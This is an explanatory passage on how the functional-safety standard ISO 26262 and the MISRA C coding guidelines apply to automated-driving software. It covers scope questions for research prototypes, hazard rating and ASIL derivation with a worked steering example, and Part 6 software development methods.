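# ISO 26262 and MISRA C in automated-driving software, and why research prototypes often set them aside

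## What ISO 26262 and MISRA C are, and which vehicles they cover

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It sets out how companies should develop the electronics and software of production cars, trucks and motorcycles so that faults do not create unreasonable danger. MISRA C is a narrower set of guidelines for writing C programs in which a mistake could hurt someone. C is common in the small control computers of vehicles, and ISO 26262 recommends MISRA C for code written in it.

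Much automated-driving software began in universities, start-ups and open-source projects, whose engineers often worked without ISO 26262 or MISRA C. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, names the lack of a convincing safety concept as a main obstacle to putting automated vehicles on the road. Schildbach also describes ISO 26262 as widely adopted in the car industry, but its relevance to highly automated vehicles as controversial. Part of the controversy is about what the standard covers.

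### Functional safety and its neighbours

In ISO 26262, functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including their software. A malfunction is a failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. The standard does not define "unreasonable" further, as Van Eikema Hommes (2016) pointed out in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that compares six standards. Engineers instead rate each hazardous event and derive an integrity level, from A to D, which determines how rigorous the work must be.

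Malfunctions come from either random hardware failures or systematic failures. Random hardware failures include a memory cell flipping or a solder joint cracking. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or manufacture, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Software has only systematic failures, because a bug is present from the time it is written and takes effect when an input triggers it.

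ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian at night because a memory fault corrupted the brake command or a programming error suppressed it. If every component worked as specified but the camera software did not recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing, the case falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF (ISO, 2022). That standard covers harm from systems that perform inadequately without malfunctioning, and also cases where a driver believes that a function is on when it is off. If an attacker broke into the car's network and blocked the brake command, the case falls under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity.

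The ISO 26262 series is based on the assumption that a system's intended functionality is safe, and it addresses faults that make the system depart from that functionality, as the introduction to ISO 21448 explains. This assumption is reasonable for an airbag controller, because engineers know quite well when an airbag should fire. But for a self-driving car, working out what the car should do in each situation is a large part of the problem. ISO 21448 identifies machine learning as an area where the safety of the intended functionality is especially relevant, and a newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024, deals directly with artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

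The software volume of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 (formally *Road vehicles — Functional safety*) also excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the 2011 text had the same exclusion and gave brake systems and adaptive cruise control among its examples. A car could therefore hesitate at every junction without raising an issue under ISO 26262.

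Reliability is different from safety. A car that won't start on cold mornings is unreliable, but it is harmless while parked in a driveway. A controller with a wrong specification can reliably do the wrong thing. The difference is clearest in systems that can fail safely, such as cruise control, which switches itself off and leaves the driver to carry on. If nobody in an automated car is ready to take over, switching off at motorway speed is itself a hazard, so availability (the ability to deliver a function on demand) becomes a safety requirement. Part 10 of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has a chapter of guidance on such requirements.

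Van Eikema Hommes found another gap in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. If a hazard must arise from some part of the system failing to meet its design intent, the analysis may miss unsafe interactions between parts that all behave as designed. ISO 21448 now covers at least some of these cases, and gives the example of a parking brake that engages while the automated driving function is active.

### Two kinds of document

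The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 26262, and its subcommittee on electrical and electronic components in road vehicles writes it. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) is a consortium of vehicle makers, suppliers and engineering firms that began in Britain. Its C working group writes MISRA C. Both are voluntary industry standards, though customers and regulators can in effect require compliance.

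Van Eikema Hommes classes ISO 26262 as a process standard and MISRA C as a design standard, and contrasts both with the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly set performance requirements. A performance requirement is a result that the finished vehicle must achieve in a given test. ISO 26262 prescribes the steps a company must follow to find hazards, turn them into requirements, design to those requirements and check the outcome, but it sets no such target for the finished product.

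The current edition has twelve parts. Part 1 is the vocabulary and Part 2 covers management. Parts 3 to 7 follow a product from concept through system, hardware and software development to production, operation, service and decommissioning, with software covered in Part 6. The remaining parts cover supporting processes, methods of analysis, general guidelines, guidance for semiconductors and an adaptation for motorcycles. Each step produces documents, such as a hazard analysis or a test report, that the standard calls work products. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), a study of adding automation to existing vehicle designs, describes the goal as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence satisfies them. The work products are that evidence, so a research team that skipped the steps has none, even if its code is good.

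MISRA C applies only to the writing of source code. C gives programmers a lot of freedom and little protection. For instance, it does not require any check to stop a program from reading past the end of an array. Van Eikema Hommes lists the weaknesses the guidelines are meant to contain: programmers misunderstand the language, compilers differ and have errors, and run-time checking is poor. MISRA C forbids or restricts the constructs that lead to these problems. It does not define safety or hazard, and does not need to for this purpose. But a program could satisfy every guideline and still make a vehicle brake at the wrong moment, because coding rules do not cover when a vehicle should brake.

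MISRA C's restriction to C also matters, since much automated-driving software is written in C++ or Python. MISRA has separate guidelines for C++ and, according to its list of publications, for code generated automatically from graphical models. The list also includes a white paper on safety arguments for automated driving, which treats personal transport as a service.

### Editions

MISRA's first publication, in 1994, was a set of development guidelines for vehicle software. The C guidelines followed in 1998 and addressed "vehicle based software". By 2004, engineers well outside the car industry were using them, and that year's edition changed the phrase to "critical systems". The next full edition was MISRA C:2012. C11, a new version of the C language, came out too close to its publication for the working group to consider. MISRA later added coverage of C11 through a series of amendments,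 which MISRA C:2023 gathered into one volume. The latest edition is MISRA C:2025. A companion document, MISRA Compliance:2020, covers what a project must do before claiming compliance.

ISO 26262, the younger of the two, adapts IEC 61508, a general functional-safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, for road vehicles. The first edition, published in November 2011, applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, along with guidance on semiconductors, fault tolerance, model-based development and the safety analysis of software. ISO reviewed and confirmed the software part in 2024 and now lists it as due for revision.

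Work on a third edition is well advanced. The German standards body's project record, DIN's *Road vehicles*, dates the start of the Part 6 revision to 21 October 2024. Second working drafts then went round for comment, a stage that closed for Part 9 on 3 March 2026 according to ISO. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the Draft International Standard, the first full version on which national standards bodies vote. The catalogue entries for Part 5, Part 8 and Part 10 all carry that date, and Part 6 is probably at the same stage. Twelve weeks run to early January 2027, so in early December 2026 the vote is still open and the 2018 text is the one in force. (Drafts of ISO 26262 from 2016 are still in circulation. They belong to the second edition.)

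The new edition's changes for automated driving are less certain. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL forecast a 2027 release, with Part 6 tailored to machine learning and guidelines on handling training data. UL made that forecast almost three years before the ballot, when preparatory work had only just begun, so it is better read as a list of what the industry wanted than as a description of the draft.

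### What an automated vehicle's software does

Engineers usually describe driving software as a stack of four stages. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) to work out where the car is and what is around it. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and a precise path with speeds along it, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. The stages roughly match the functions that ISO 21448 lists as the driving task: monitoring the environment, planning manoeuvres, and controlling sideways and lengthways motion. Errors in one stage affect the later ones, so if perception misses a pedestrian, control may accurately follow a path that kills them. Some newer systems merge several stages into one large neural network, which still has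 to do the same jobs, although the boundaries between them are harder to find.

The engineering society SAE International, in its document J3016, grades driving automation by how much of the driving task the car takes over. At Level 0 the human drives, and the car at most gives warnings or intervenes briefly. A Level 1 system sustains either steering or speed control, and a Level 2 system sustains both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, but the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, for example by stopping in a safe place, so no human has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system does the same without the limits on conditions. The levels describe how the design is meant to divide the driving between human and car, not how well the car drives. A university car can therefore be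 a Level 4 prototype even if it drives poorly and needs a safety driver, a trained person who must take over when the automation fails.

### Which vehicles are in scope

ISO 26262 applies to safety-related systems that include electrical or electronic parts and are, in ISO's words, "installed in series production road vehicles, excluding mopeds". It excludes one-off systems in special vehicles, such as those for drivers with disabilities, and systems that were already on sale or in development when the edition appeared. The scope clause also covers two cases that matter for automated driving, which are altering an existing system and combining a system developed to the standard with one that was not. In either case, the company tailors the safety lifecycle by selecting and adapting the activities that the change calls for.

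A university might buy an ordinary car and add sensors and a computer to run its own driving stack. The carmaker will normally have developed the brakes and steering to ISO 26262. The added system is out of scope because it is a research prototype, built to learn from or to demonstrate an idea and never meant for sale. The consultancy NewTec reads the standard this way in its *ISO 26262*, which lists prototypes, racing vehicles and special vehicles from small-series or one-off production as unaffected. The carmaker's work gives the team only limited assurance, because it covered the car as it left the factory, without an added computer sending commands to the steering.

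ISO 26262's methods can still be useful for vehicles outside its scope. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* calls the standard the closest fit for analysing functional safety, while acknowledging that the edition it used did not cover heavy goods vehicles.

ISO 26262 covers the development of the system in a supplier's pre-series test vehicle from the beginning, even though the vehicle looks much like a research prototype and will never reach a customer. The system is meant for series production, and the standard's lifecycle begins at the concept phase, years before production starts. A supplier who has no customer yet can still work to the standard by treating the product as a "safety element out of context", a component developed on stated assumptions about a vehicle that is not yet known.

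The hardest case is a company that buys a few hundred production cars, fits each with the same automated-driving system and carries paying passengers. ISO 26262 seems to cover this fleet, because the base cars are series-production road vehicles, the system is installed in them, and the scope clause sets no minimum number. The clause's provisions on altering existing systems also describe a retrofit fairly exactly. One could argue that the fleet is small-series production of special vehicles, which NewTec's reading would exclude, but the exclusion of special vehicles concerns unique systems, and this design is repeated across a fleet. An operator who preferred the narrow reading could not turn to ISO's SOTIF standard instead, because its scope is also limited to series-production road vehicles.

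The third edition may not settle the point. The catalogue entries for its drafts repeat the 2018 scope word for word. But the entry for the new Part 5 also still refers to the 2018 versions of Parts 10 and 11, so ISO may simply have carried the old text over.

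## How a hazard becomes a safety integrity level

In ISO 26262, engineers assign Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone and rate each one. ASIL D is the most demanding level. A rating of QM, for quality management, means that the function needs no ISO 26262 safety measures and that ordinary good engineering is enough. The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply, as ISO explains in the introduction to Part 3, so the same line of code may have to meet very different requirements depending on the level it inherits.

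### From the item to the hazardous event

Engineers first define the item, the vehicle-level system or function they are applying the standard to. The definition covers what the function does, its limits and how it interacts with the rest of the vehicle, but not how the hardware and software will implement it. According to Schildbach, an item must contain at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. A planning algorithm alone therefore can't be an item, so a team that has written only a planner has to make assumptions about the rest of the car before it can rate any hazards.

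The choice of boundary affects the ASIL. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the method for NHTSA to a generic system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. They point out that unintended sideways motion may get a lower ASIL as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because the analyst assumes that the driver can still steer to correct motion caused by the brakes.

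The next step is to search for malfunctions, for which ISO 26262 does not prescribe a method. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), the summary report of the same project, describes one in which analysts consider what would happen if each function were lost, too strong, too weak, intermittent, in the wrong direction, unrequested or stuck. For lane centring, this and a second method yielded a list of five vehicle-level hazards, including too much steering, too little steering and sudden loss of the function.

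An analyst must combine a hazard with a situation before rating it. ISO 26262 calls this combination a hazardous event. A steering fault that is harmless in a parked car can kill on a motorway bend. Becker and colleagues built 48 situations by varying speed, type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians were present.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Severity describes the harm if the event ends in a crash. S0 means no injuries, S1 light or moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 fatal injuries or ones the victim may not survive. One method offered in the standard uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 to 6. An event is S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 5 or 6, and S2 if it isn't S3 but carries more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 3 or above. *STEAM &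 MoSAFE* (2023) explains that, for collisions, analysts can estimate these chances from the change in the car's velocity and from crash statistics.

Exposure describes how often the vehicle is in the situation, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). Becker and colleagues used E4 for situations that take up more than 10% of operating time. The HARA takes the malfunction as given, so neither exposure nor any other part of the rating reflects how likely the fault is. The resulting ASIL determines how much work must go into making the malfunction unlikely.

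The standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid the harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". Its classes run from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). The persons involved can include passengers and bystanders, but most analyses concentrate on the driver, whom Schildbach describes as average, in a suitable condition and with standard training.

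### The ASIL table

The three classes together give the ASIL:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
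| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach also gives a shortcut. If none of the classes is zero, the sum of their numbers determines the result: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. If any class is zero, the event gets no ASIL. The shortcut reproduces the table exactly, but it is not the standard's own wording.

Half of the 36 combinations give QM, and only one gives D. A fatal hazard can be rated A or even QM if the situation is rare or the driver can easily cope. Becker and colleagues stress that the lower rating doesn't make the hazard less severe. The analyst rates the hazard in every situation and assigns it the highest resulting ASIL.

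### One steering fault, rated twice

Suppose a production car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while its occupants read. A software fault produces a steering command far larger than the planned path needs, and the car swerves out of its lane.

The item is the automated driving function, including its sensors and the steering it commands. The malfunction is too much steering, and the hazardous event is an unintended swerve at motorway speed. The car may hit a barrier or another vehicle hard enough to kill, so severity is S3. The function is designed for motorways and will spend well over a tenth of its operating time on them, so exposure is E4. Nobody in the car is watching the road or holding the wheel, so controllability is C3. The three class numbers add up to 10, which makes the event ASIL D.

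This agrees with the NHTSA work. Becker and colleagues rated excessive steering in a Level 3 car on an undivided highway, at between 40 and 100 km/h, as S3, E4 and C3. They considered a head-on collision and noted, for controllability, that an alert might not give the driver enough time to take over. They derived the safety goal of preventing excessive sideways adjustment that takes the car out of its lane or off the road.

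The same software, with the same bug, could also run in a research car doing 15 km/h on an empty closed track, with a trained driver whose hands are close to the wheel and whose foot is over the brake. A swerve might end in a bump against a barrier, so S1 is a high estimate of severity. The driver can stop the car, which suggests C1. Exposure stays at E4 because a car that never leaves the track is always in this situation. The sum is 6, which gives QM. If technicians were working on foot beside the course, S2 would be easier to defend and the result would be ASIL A.

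The rating has fallen from the top of the scale to the bottom without any change to the code. But the second rating is only an analogy, which ISO 26262 does not sanction. As Brewer and colleagues explain, ASILs are based on the situations a system will meet over the vehicle's lifetime, not during an afternoon on a test track. The controllability classes also assume an ordinary driver, not a test driver whose job is to catch this fault, and even test drivers have sometimes failed to catch one.

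A supplier testing a future product therefore can't classify the software as QM by rating only the track session, because the item is still the motorway function and its safety goal is still ASIL D. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, likewise calls for compliance when companies test pre-production vehicles, though not for most laboratory samples.

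Low speed is a valid reason for a lower rating when the finished vehicle can't go fast, because none of its situations then involves high speed. *Risk Assessment*, from the Autoware Foundation, the organisation behind an open-source driving stack, covers low-speed autonomous vehicles as a class. The research car on the track, however, is slow only because of its driver and the test plan.

### When no human is expected to take over

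Most driver-assistance functions get a lower ASIL than their worst crash might suggest, because a driver can correct them. In Becker and colleagues' analysis, too little steering got ASIL B at Level 1 and at Level 2 with an attentive driver, but ASIL D at Level 2 with an inattentive driver and at every higher level. Too much steering got ASIL D at all levels, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves even an attentive driver too little time to react.

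They included the inattentive Level 2 driver because people foreseeably misuse such systems. One study they cite found that a disengaged driver took about 0.7 seconds to respond with the steering wheel after a warning, and others suggested that a driver's attention can take around 10 seconds to return to the road. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 330 metres in 10 seconds.

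Some Level 4 and 5 designs have no steering wheel or pedals. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for these vehicles, and used C3 throughout as the most conservative choice. Schildbach likewise expects the controllability rating generally to rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards. If every event is rated C3, only the right-hand column of the table applies. With C1, nine of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure give QM, but with C3 only three do, and every S3 event gets at least ASIL A.

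The higher ratings also apply to unchanged parts of the car. Brewer and colleagues rated ordinary steering and brakes assuming that an attentive driver could quickly deal with a fault. That assumption may no longer hold when the same parts carry out an automated system's commands. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* adds that drivers also notice hazards. For example, a driver would smell a fire that began with a short circuit in the entertainment system, but an empty car needs a sensor in the right place to detect it.

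Giving every event C3 is cautious, but controllability then no longer distinguishes a car with a good backup system from one with none. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two measures to fill the gap. The first, "transferability", is the car's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe condition before the fault causes harm. They grade it from T0, a seamless transfer, to T3, no achievable fallback, using the success rate in tests and allowing for statistical uncertainty. A car that can normally pull onto the hard shoulder may get a worse grade where the shoulder is blocked. The second, "predictability", is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do.

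A fallback system that lowers the main system's ASIL should not also count as the safety measure that satisfies the safety goal, because that would count it twice. Shinde and colleagues offer their measures as a supplement to the standard's process, which reduces the risk of double counting but doesn't remove it.

### From safety goals to software

Engineers set a safety goal for each hazardous event that has an ASIL. The goal is a top-level requirement, such as "prevent excessive steering", and if it covers several hazardous events, it takes the highest ASIL among them. Engineers then derive functional safety requirements from the goals, technical requirements from those, and then requirements for particular hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the requirements above it.

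Requirements on signals from outside the item can inherit a high ASIL. Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements from five safety goals. One cause they found for excessive steering was electromagnetic interference that corrupts the speed signal from the brake system, so that the lane-centring computer calculates the wrong steering angle. A requirement to protect this external signal would inherit ASIL D.

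ASIL D work is expensive, and for some complex components it may be impossible. ISO 26262 allows decomposition, in which engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, at least one of them at a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, written B(D) plus B(D) with the original level in brackets, or C(D) plus A(D). C splits into B(C) plus A(C), and B into A(B) plus A(B). At any level, one element may keep the full ASIL while the other drops to QM. Engineers usually rely on this option when they pair a small safety monitor with a complex planner.

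Both elements must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and they must be sufficiently independent. For example, a requirement might be that no steering command may exceed a safe limit for the car's speed. The driving computer could check each command before sending it, and the steering controller could check it again on arrival. Each check could then be ASIL B(D). But if both checks use the same speed sensor, one wrong reading makes both checks fail, so the decomposition is invalid.

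Running the same program on two computers does not protect against bugs, since both copies contain them. Writing the program twice, with separate teams, may not help much either. Schildbach cites studies in which independent teams were likely to make the same errors.

When software of different ASILs shares a computer, all of it must meet the highest ASIL present unless engineers can show that a fault in a less critical element can't make a more critical one fail. This condition is called freedom from interference. A logging program that writes past the end of an array, for example, might violate it by overwriting the steering limit.

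Interference can occur through memory, through timing and execution, or through communication. ZVEI and Schildbach describe countermeasures for each:

- A hardware memory protection unit stops one program from writing to another's memory. ASIL C and D typically require this. At lower levels it may be enough to store each important value with a bit-inverted copy and compare the two.
- A watchdog detects when a task runs too long or in the wrong order.
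- End-to-end checks on messages detect data that intermediate software has corrupted.

The protection mechanism must meet the highest ASIL on the computer, and it slows the software down and complicates the design. ZVEI's alternative is to develop everything to the highest ASIL, which avoids the partitions but makes it harder to include third-party software whose development process is unknown. Neither option suits a typical research stack, which runs many borrowed libraries on one powerful computer. Schildbach considers freedom from interference a particular challenge in such centralised designs.

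### How far the ratings can be trusted

Much of the engineering depends on three judgements, and competent people can disagree about them. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) analysed a fully automated vehicle project at the supplier Continental and rated a loss of steering control on a highway as S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. Becker and colleagues gave the loss of lane centring at Levels 4 and 5 ASIL D, which requires E4. The faults are not identical, but the difference between ASIL C and ASIL D here comes entirely from one exposure class.

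Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, write that HARA in cars, aviation and the process industry "suffers from the issues of validity and reliability", and propose making the ratings more objective. Kemmann (2015), in *SAHARA*, attributes the problem to a process that relies on creativity techniques such as brainstorming, and replaces it with a structured model so that the outcome depends less on the experts' experience. Standard tables of exposure values from the German car industry association also help for familiar situations.

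The rule of taking the highest ASIL also gives some protection, because an analyst who underrates one situation may still find the right level in another. But it does not determine how finely to divide the situations, and the four systems in the NHTSA project had between 14 and 201 each. Motorway driving may be E4, but motorway driving in heavy rain past roadworks is much rarer, so an analyst who divides finely enough can lower the exposure of every event.

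Exposure is even harder to estimate for automated driving. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that exposure depends on the driving system itself. For example, if a cautious automated car leaves long gaps, other vehicles may cut in more often than they would in front of a human driver. The paper also describes an earlier study that based its exposure figures on experienced human drivers following a prescribed route, and those figures may not apply to an automated car.

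One answer is to limit what the vehicle is used for. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) presents a detailed HARA for a Level 4 vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway, with no human supervising it. So the method can work without a driver, at least where the situations are few enough to list, which they are not for a robotaxi in a city.

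Others would change what the analysis produces. *Risk Management Core* (2023) objects that ISO 26262 represents risk only implicitly and merges the amount of risk reduction with the integrity of the measures that achieve it. For instance, ASIL B can stand for a rare but uncontrollable fatal crash (S3, E2, C3) or a common one with light injuries (S1, E4, C3). The analysis also gives no total risk, because in practice the industry checks each hazard separately for unreasonable risk, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes.

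In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues propose a version of HARA for automated driving that starts from numerical limits on how often each class of harm may occur. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes similar limits for SOTIF, such as a maximum crash rate for each severity class. Suppose the limit is one crash in 10 million hours and a dangerous situation arises once every 1,000 hours. The car may then crash in at most one in 10,000 of those situations. This calculation still requires an estimate of exposure, which may be poor before launch. But an operator can check the 1,000-hour figure against its fleet's driving records and tighten the requirement if the situation is more common than estimated.

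## What ISO 26262 requires of software development

Once a software requirement has an ASIL, Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets out how a company must develop the code that meets it. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the underlying principle of Part 6 is that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable. Part 6 sets no limit on the number of bugs. The paper counts 83 methods in the 2011 edition. Some, such as coding rules, prevent faults. Reviews and tests find faults for developers to repair, and fault-tolerance methods keep the remaining faults from causing failures.

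The standard concentrates on process partly because nobody can test software exhaustively. A function with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 quintillion input combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Schildbach reports wide agreement among engineers that the development process matters most for software quality. That agreement is a judgment rather than a measured effect, and Part 6 gives no figure for how many faults any of its methods removes.

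### The V-model

After a general clause on processes, languages and tools, Part 6 covers six steps. Engineers draw them as a V, with each step on the way up level with the step it checks. On the way down, the team writes the software safety requirements, designs the architecture (the components and how they interact), and then designs and codes the units, which are the smallest pieces, often single functions. On the way up, the team verifies the units against their design, integrates them and verifies the result against the architecture, and tests the complete embedded software against the safety requirements.

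Schildbach finds this model hard to combine with agile development, in which teams work in short cycles and revise their requirements as they learn. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) does allow agile methods, and gives continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and retests the software automatically, as a useful example. But a team can't use agile methods as a reason to omit safety measures or the necessary documentation. It could repeat the steps of the V every two weeks, as long as the requirements, design, code and tests remain consistent with each other.

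### One requirement, from safety goal to test result

Traceability means that anyone can follow the links from a hazard to the code that deals with it and the tests that check that code. The links run from safety goals to software requirements and then to the evidence. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) gives test results, analyses and expert opinion as examples of evidence.

ZVEI traces part of such a chain for a steering column lock, which blocks a parked car's steering wheel to prevent theft. The lock must not engage while the car is moving, so the software receives the car's speed over the in-vehicle network and allows locking only when the speed is zero. For each component, the analysts ask how its output could be wrong and whether the error would break the safety requirement. A false request to lock is harmless because the next component still checks the speed, but a false speed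 of zero is dangerous. The analysts therefore add a requirement that the software may report zero only if the speed message passes an end-to-end check.

ZVEI's example ends with the revised architecture. A team might complete the chain like this:

| Step | What the team produces |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The steering column must not lock while the car is moving (ASIL D) |
| Software safety requirement | Report a speed of zero only if the speed message passes its end-to-end check |
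| Architecture | The speed-processing component is responsible for this requirement |
| Unit design and code | A function checks the message's checksum and sequence number, then returns a speed or "invalid" |
| Unit test | Given a zero-speed message with a wrong checksum, the function returns "invalid" |
| Integration test | Given the same message, the locking component sends no lock command |
| Test of the embedded software | On the real control unit, with a simulated car at 50 km/h, corrupted messages do not engage the lock |

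Each entry carries the identifier of the one above it. If developers change the checksum function, they can follow these links to find which tests to repeat and which safety goal the change could affect. They can also trace code back to its requirement. If code has no link to a requirement, either the requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

ZVEI's rule is that the team must take a measure against any component failure that would violate a safety requirement. Because software doesn't wear out, the analysis doesn't multiply the harm of a fault by its probability, as hardware analyses often do. No further check was available for the component that finally operates the lock, so ZVEI's measure is to keep that component simple and develop it to ASIL D.

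### How to read the method tables

Most of Part 6's detailed advice is in tables that rate methods for each ASIL. The mark ++ means highly recommended, + means recommended, and o means no recommendation for or against. No mark makes a method mandatory, but a team can't simply ignore the recommendations.

The numbering of the entries determines how much freedom the team has in choosing methods. If the entries are numbered 1, 2, 3, every recommended and highly recommended method applies, though the team may substitute an unlisted method if it explains why the substitute meets the requirement. Entries labelled 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives, from which the team chooses a suitable combination that may also include unlisted methods. It should prefer the more strongly recommended methods and must justify its choice.

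The tables for coding, unit design, unit verification and coverage all use letters. So a team can use recursion despite the "no recursion" entry, even at ASIL D, if it argues that its overall combination of methods still meets the requirement behind the table. A team can also leave a whole requirement unmet if it shows that the requirement doesn't apply to the project, or if it gives a rationale that is evaluated under the standard's management rules.

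### Architecture

The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the standard's architectural principles, which include small components, small interfaces, loose coupling, restricted use of interrupts, and isolation between components. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and the consortium promotes its use in critical systems. Most of these principles limit how far a fault can spread and how much code an engineer must read to understand a change. Interrupts are restricted because they suspend whatever is running, which makes the order and timing of events harder to predict.

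The team also has to estimate upper limits on the execution time, memory and communication the software will need. The standard lists reviews, simulation, formal proof, and analyses of control flow, data flow and scheduling as verification methods. A scheduling analysis might show that the steering task always finishes before its deadline, even when every other task needs the processor at the same time.

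### Coding topics and unit design

Part 6 calls for a programming language with an unambiguous definition and support for modular, structured programs, but does not prescribe a specific one. Where a language does not meet these criteria, coding guidelines or the development environment must compensate, and Table 1 lists the topics to cover. The marks below are from *Software Quality Objectives for Source Code* (2021), a guide by MathWorks, which sells verification tools. The last column gives the usual engineering reason.

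| Coding topic | A | B | C | D | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Simple code has fewer paths to review and test |
| Language subset | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Excludes constructs that are ambiguous or easy to misuse; for C, teams usually choose MISRA C |
| Strong typing | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Stops a program from treating one kind of data as another |
| Defensive techniques | + | + | ++ | ++ | Code checks its inputs instead of trusting them |
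| Well-trusted design principles | + | + | ++ | ++ | Engineers know how familiar designs fail |
| Unambiguous diagrams | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Two readers should build the same thing |
| Style guides | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Mistakes stand out in uniform code |
| Naming conventions | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | A name that includes the unit helps prevent confusion between km/h and m/s |
| Concurrency | + | + | + | + | Tasks running at the same time can corrupt shared data or block each other |

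Table 6 contains the design principles for individual units. Again the marks are from MathWorks:

| Unit design principle | A | B | C | D | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry and one exit per function | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | The function always reaches its final clean-up step |
| No dynamic objects or variables, or else a test while creating them | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Memory can run out, and the time to allocate it varies |
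| Initialise variables | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | An unset variable may hold leftover data |
| No multiple use of variable names | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | A programmer may read or change the wrong variable |
| Avoid global variables or justify them | + | + | ++ | ++ | Any part of the program can change them |
| Restricted use of pointers | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | A wrong memory address can make code overwrite unrelated data |
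| No implicit type conversions | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | The compiler may silently change or truncate a value |
| No hidden data flow or control flow | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Reviewers need to see what affects what |
| No unconditional jumps | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Jumps make the paths through a function hard to follow |
| No recursion | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Each nested call takes more memory, so the maximum is hard to establish |

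The recursion entry matters for planning software because a natural way to explore a tree of possible manoeuvres is with a function that calls itself for each branch. Developers can usually replace the recursion with a loop that stores unexplored branches in a fixed-size array, which gives the search a known memory limit.

The single-exit principle is probably the most debatable. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium argues that returning early on an error is widely considered safer than nesting the normal case inside several conditions, and that an assessor may accept it with a justification. This argument depends partly on Rust's checks on error handling. Early returns can also make C code easier to read, but a C programmer who adds one can more easily forget to release a resource.

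### Memory allocated at run time

A program can reserve memory before it starts work or request it as needed from a shared pool called the heap. The heap is convenient in driving software because nobody knows in advance how many pedestrians the cameras will detect, and the program can store them in a list that grows. In C++, common list and array types request the extra memory automatically, so a reader may not notice the request in the code.

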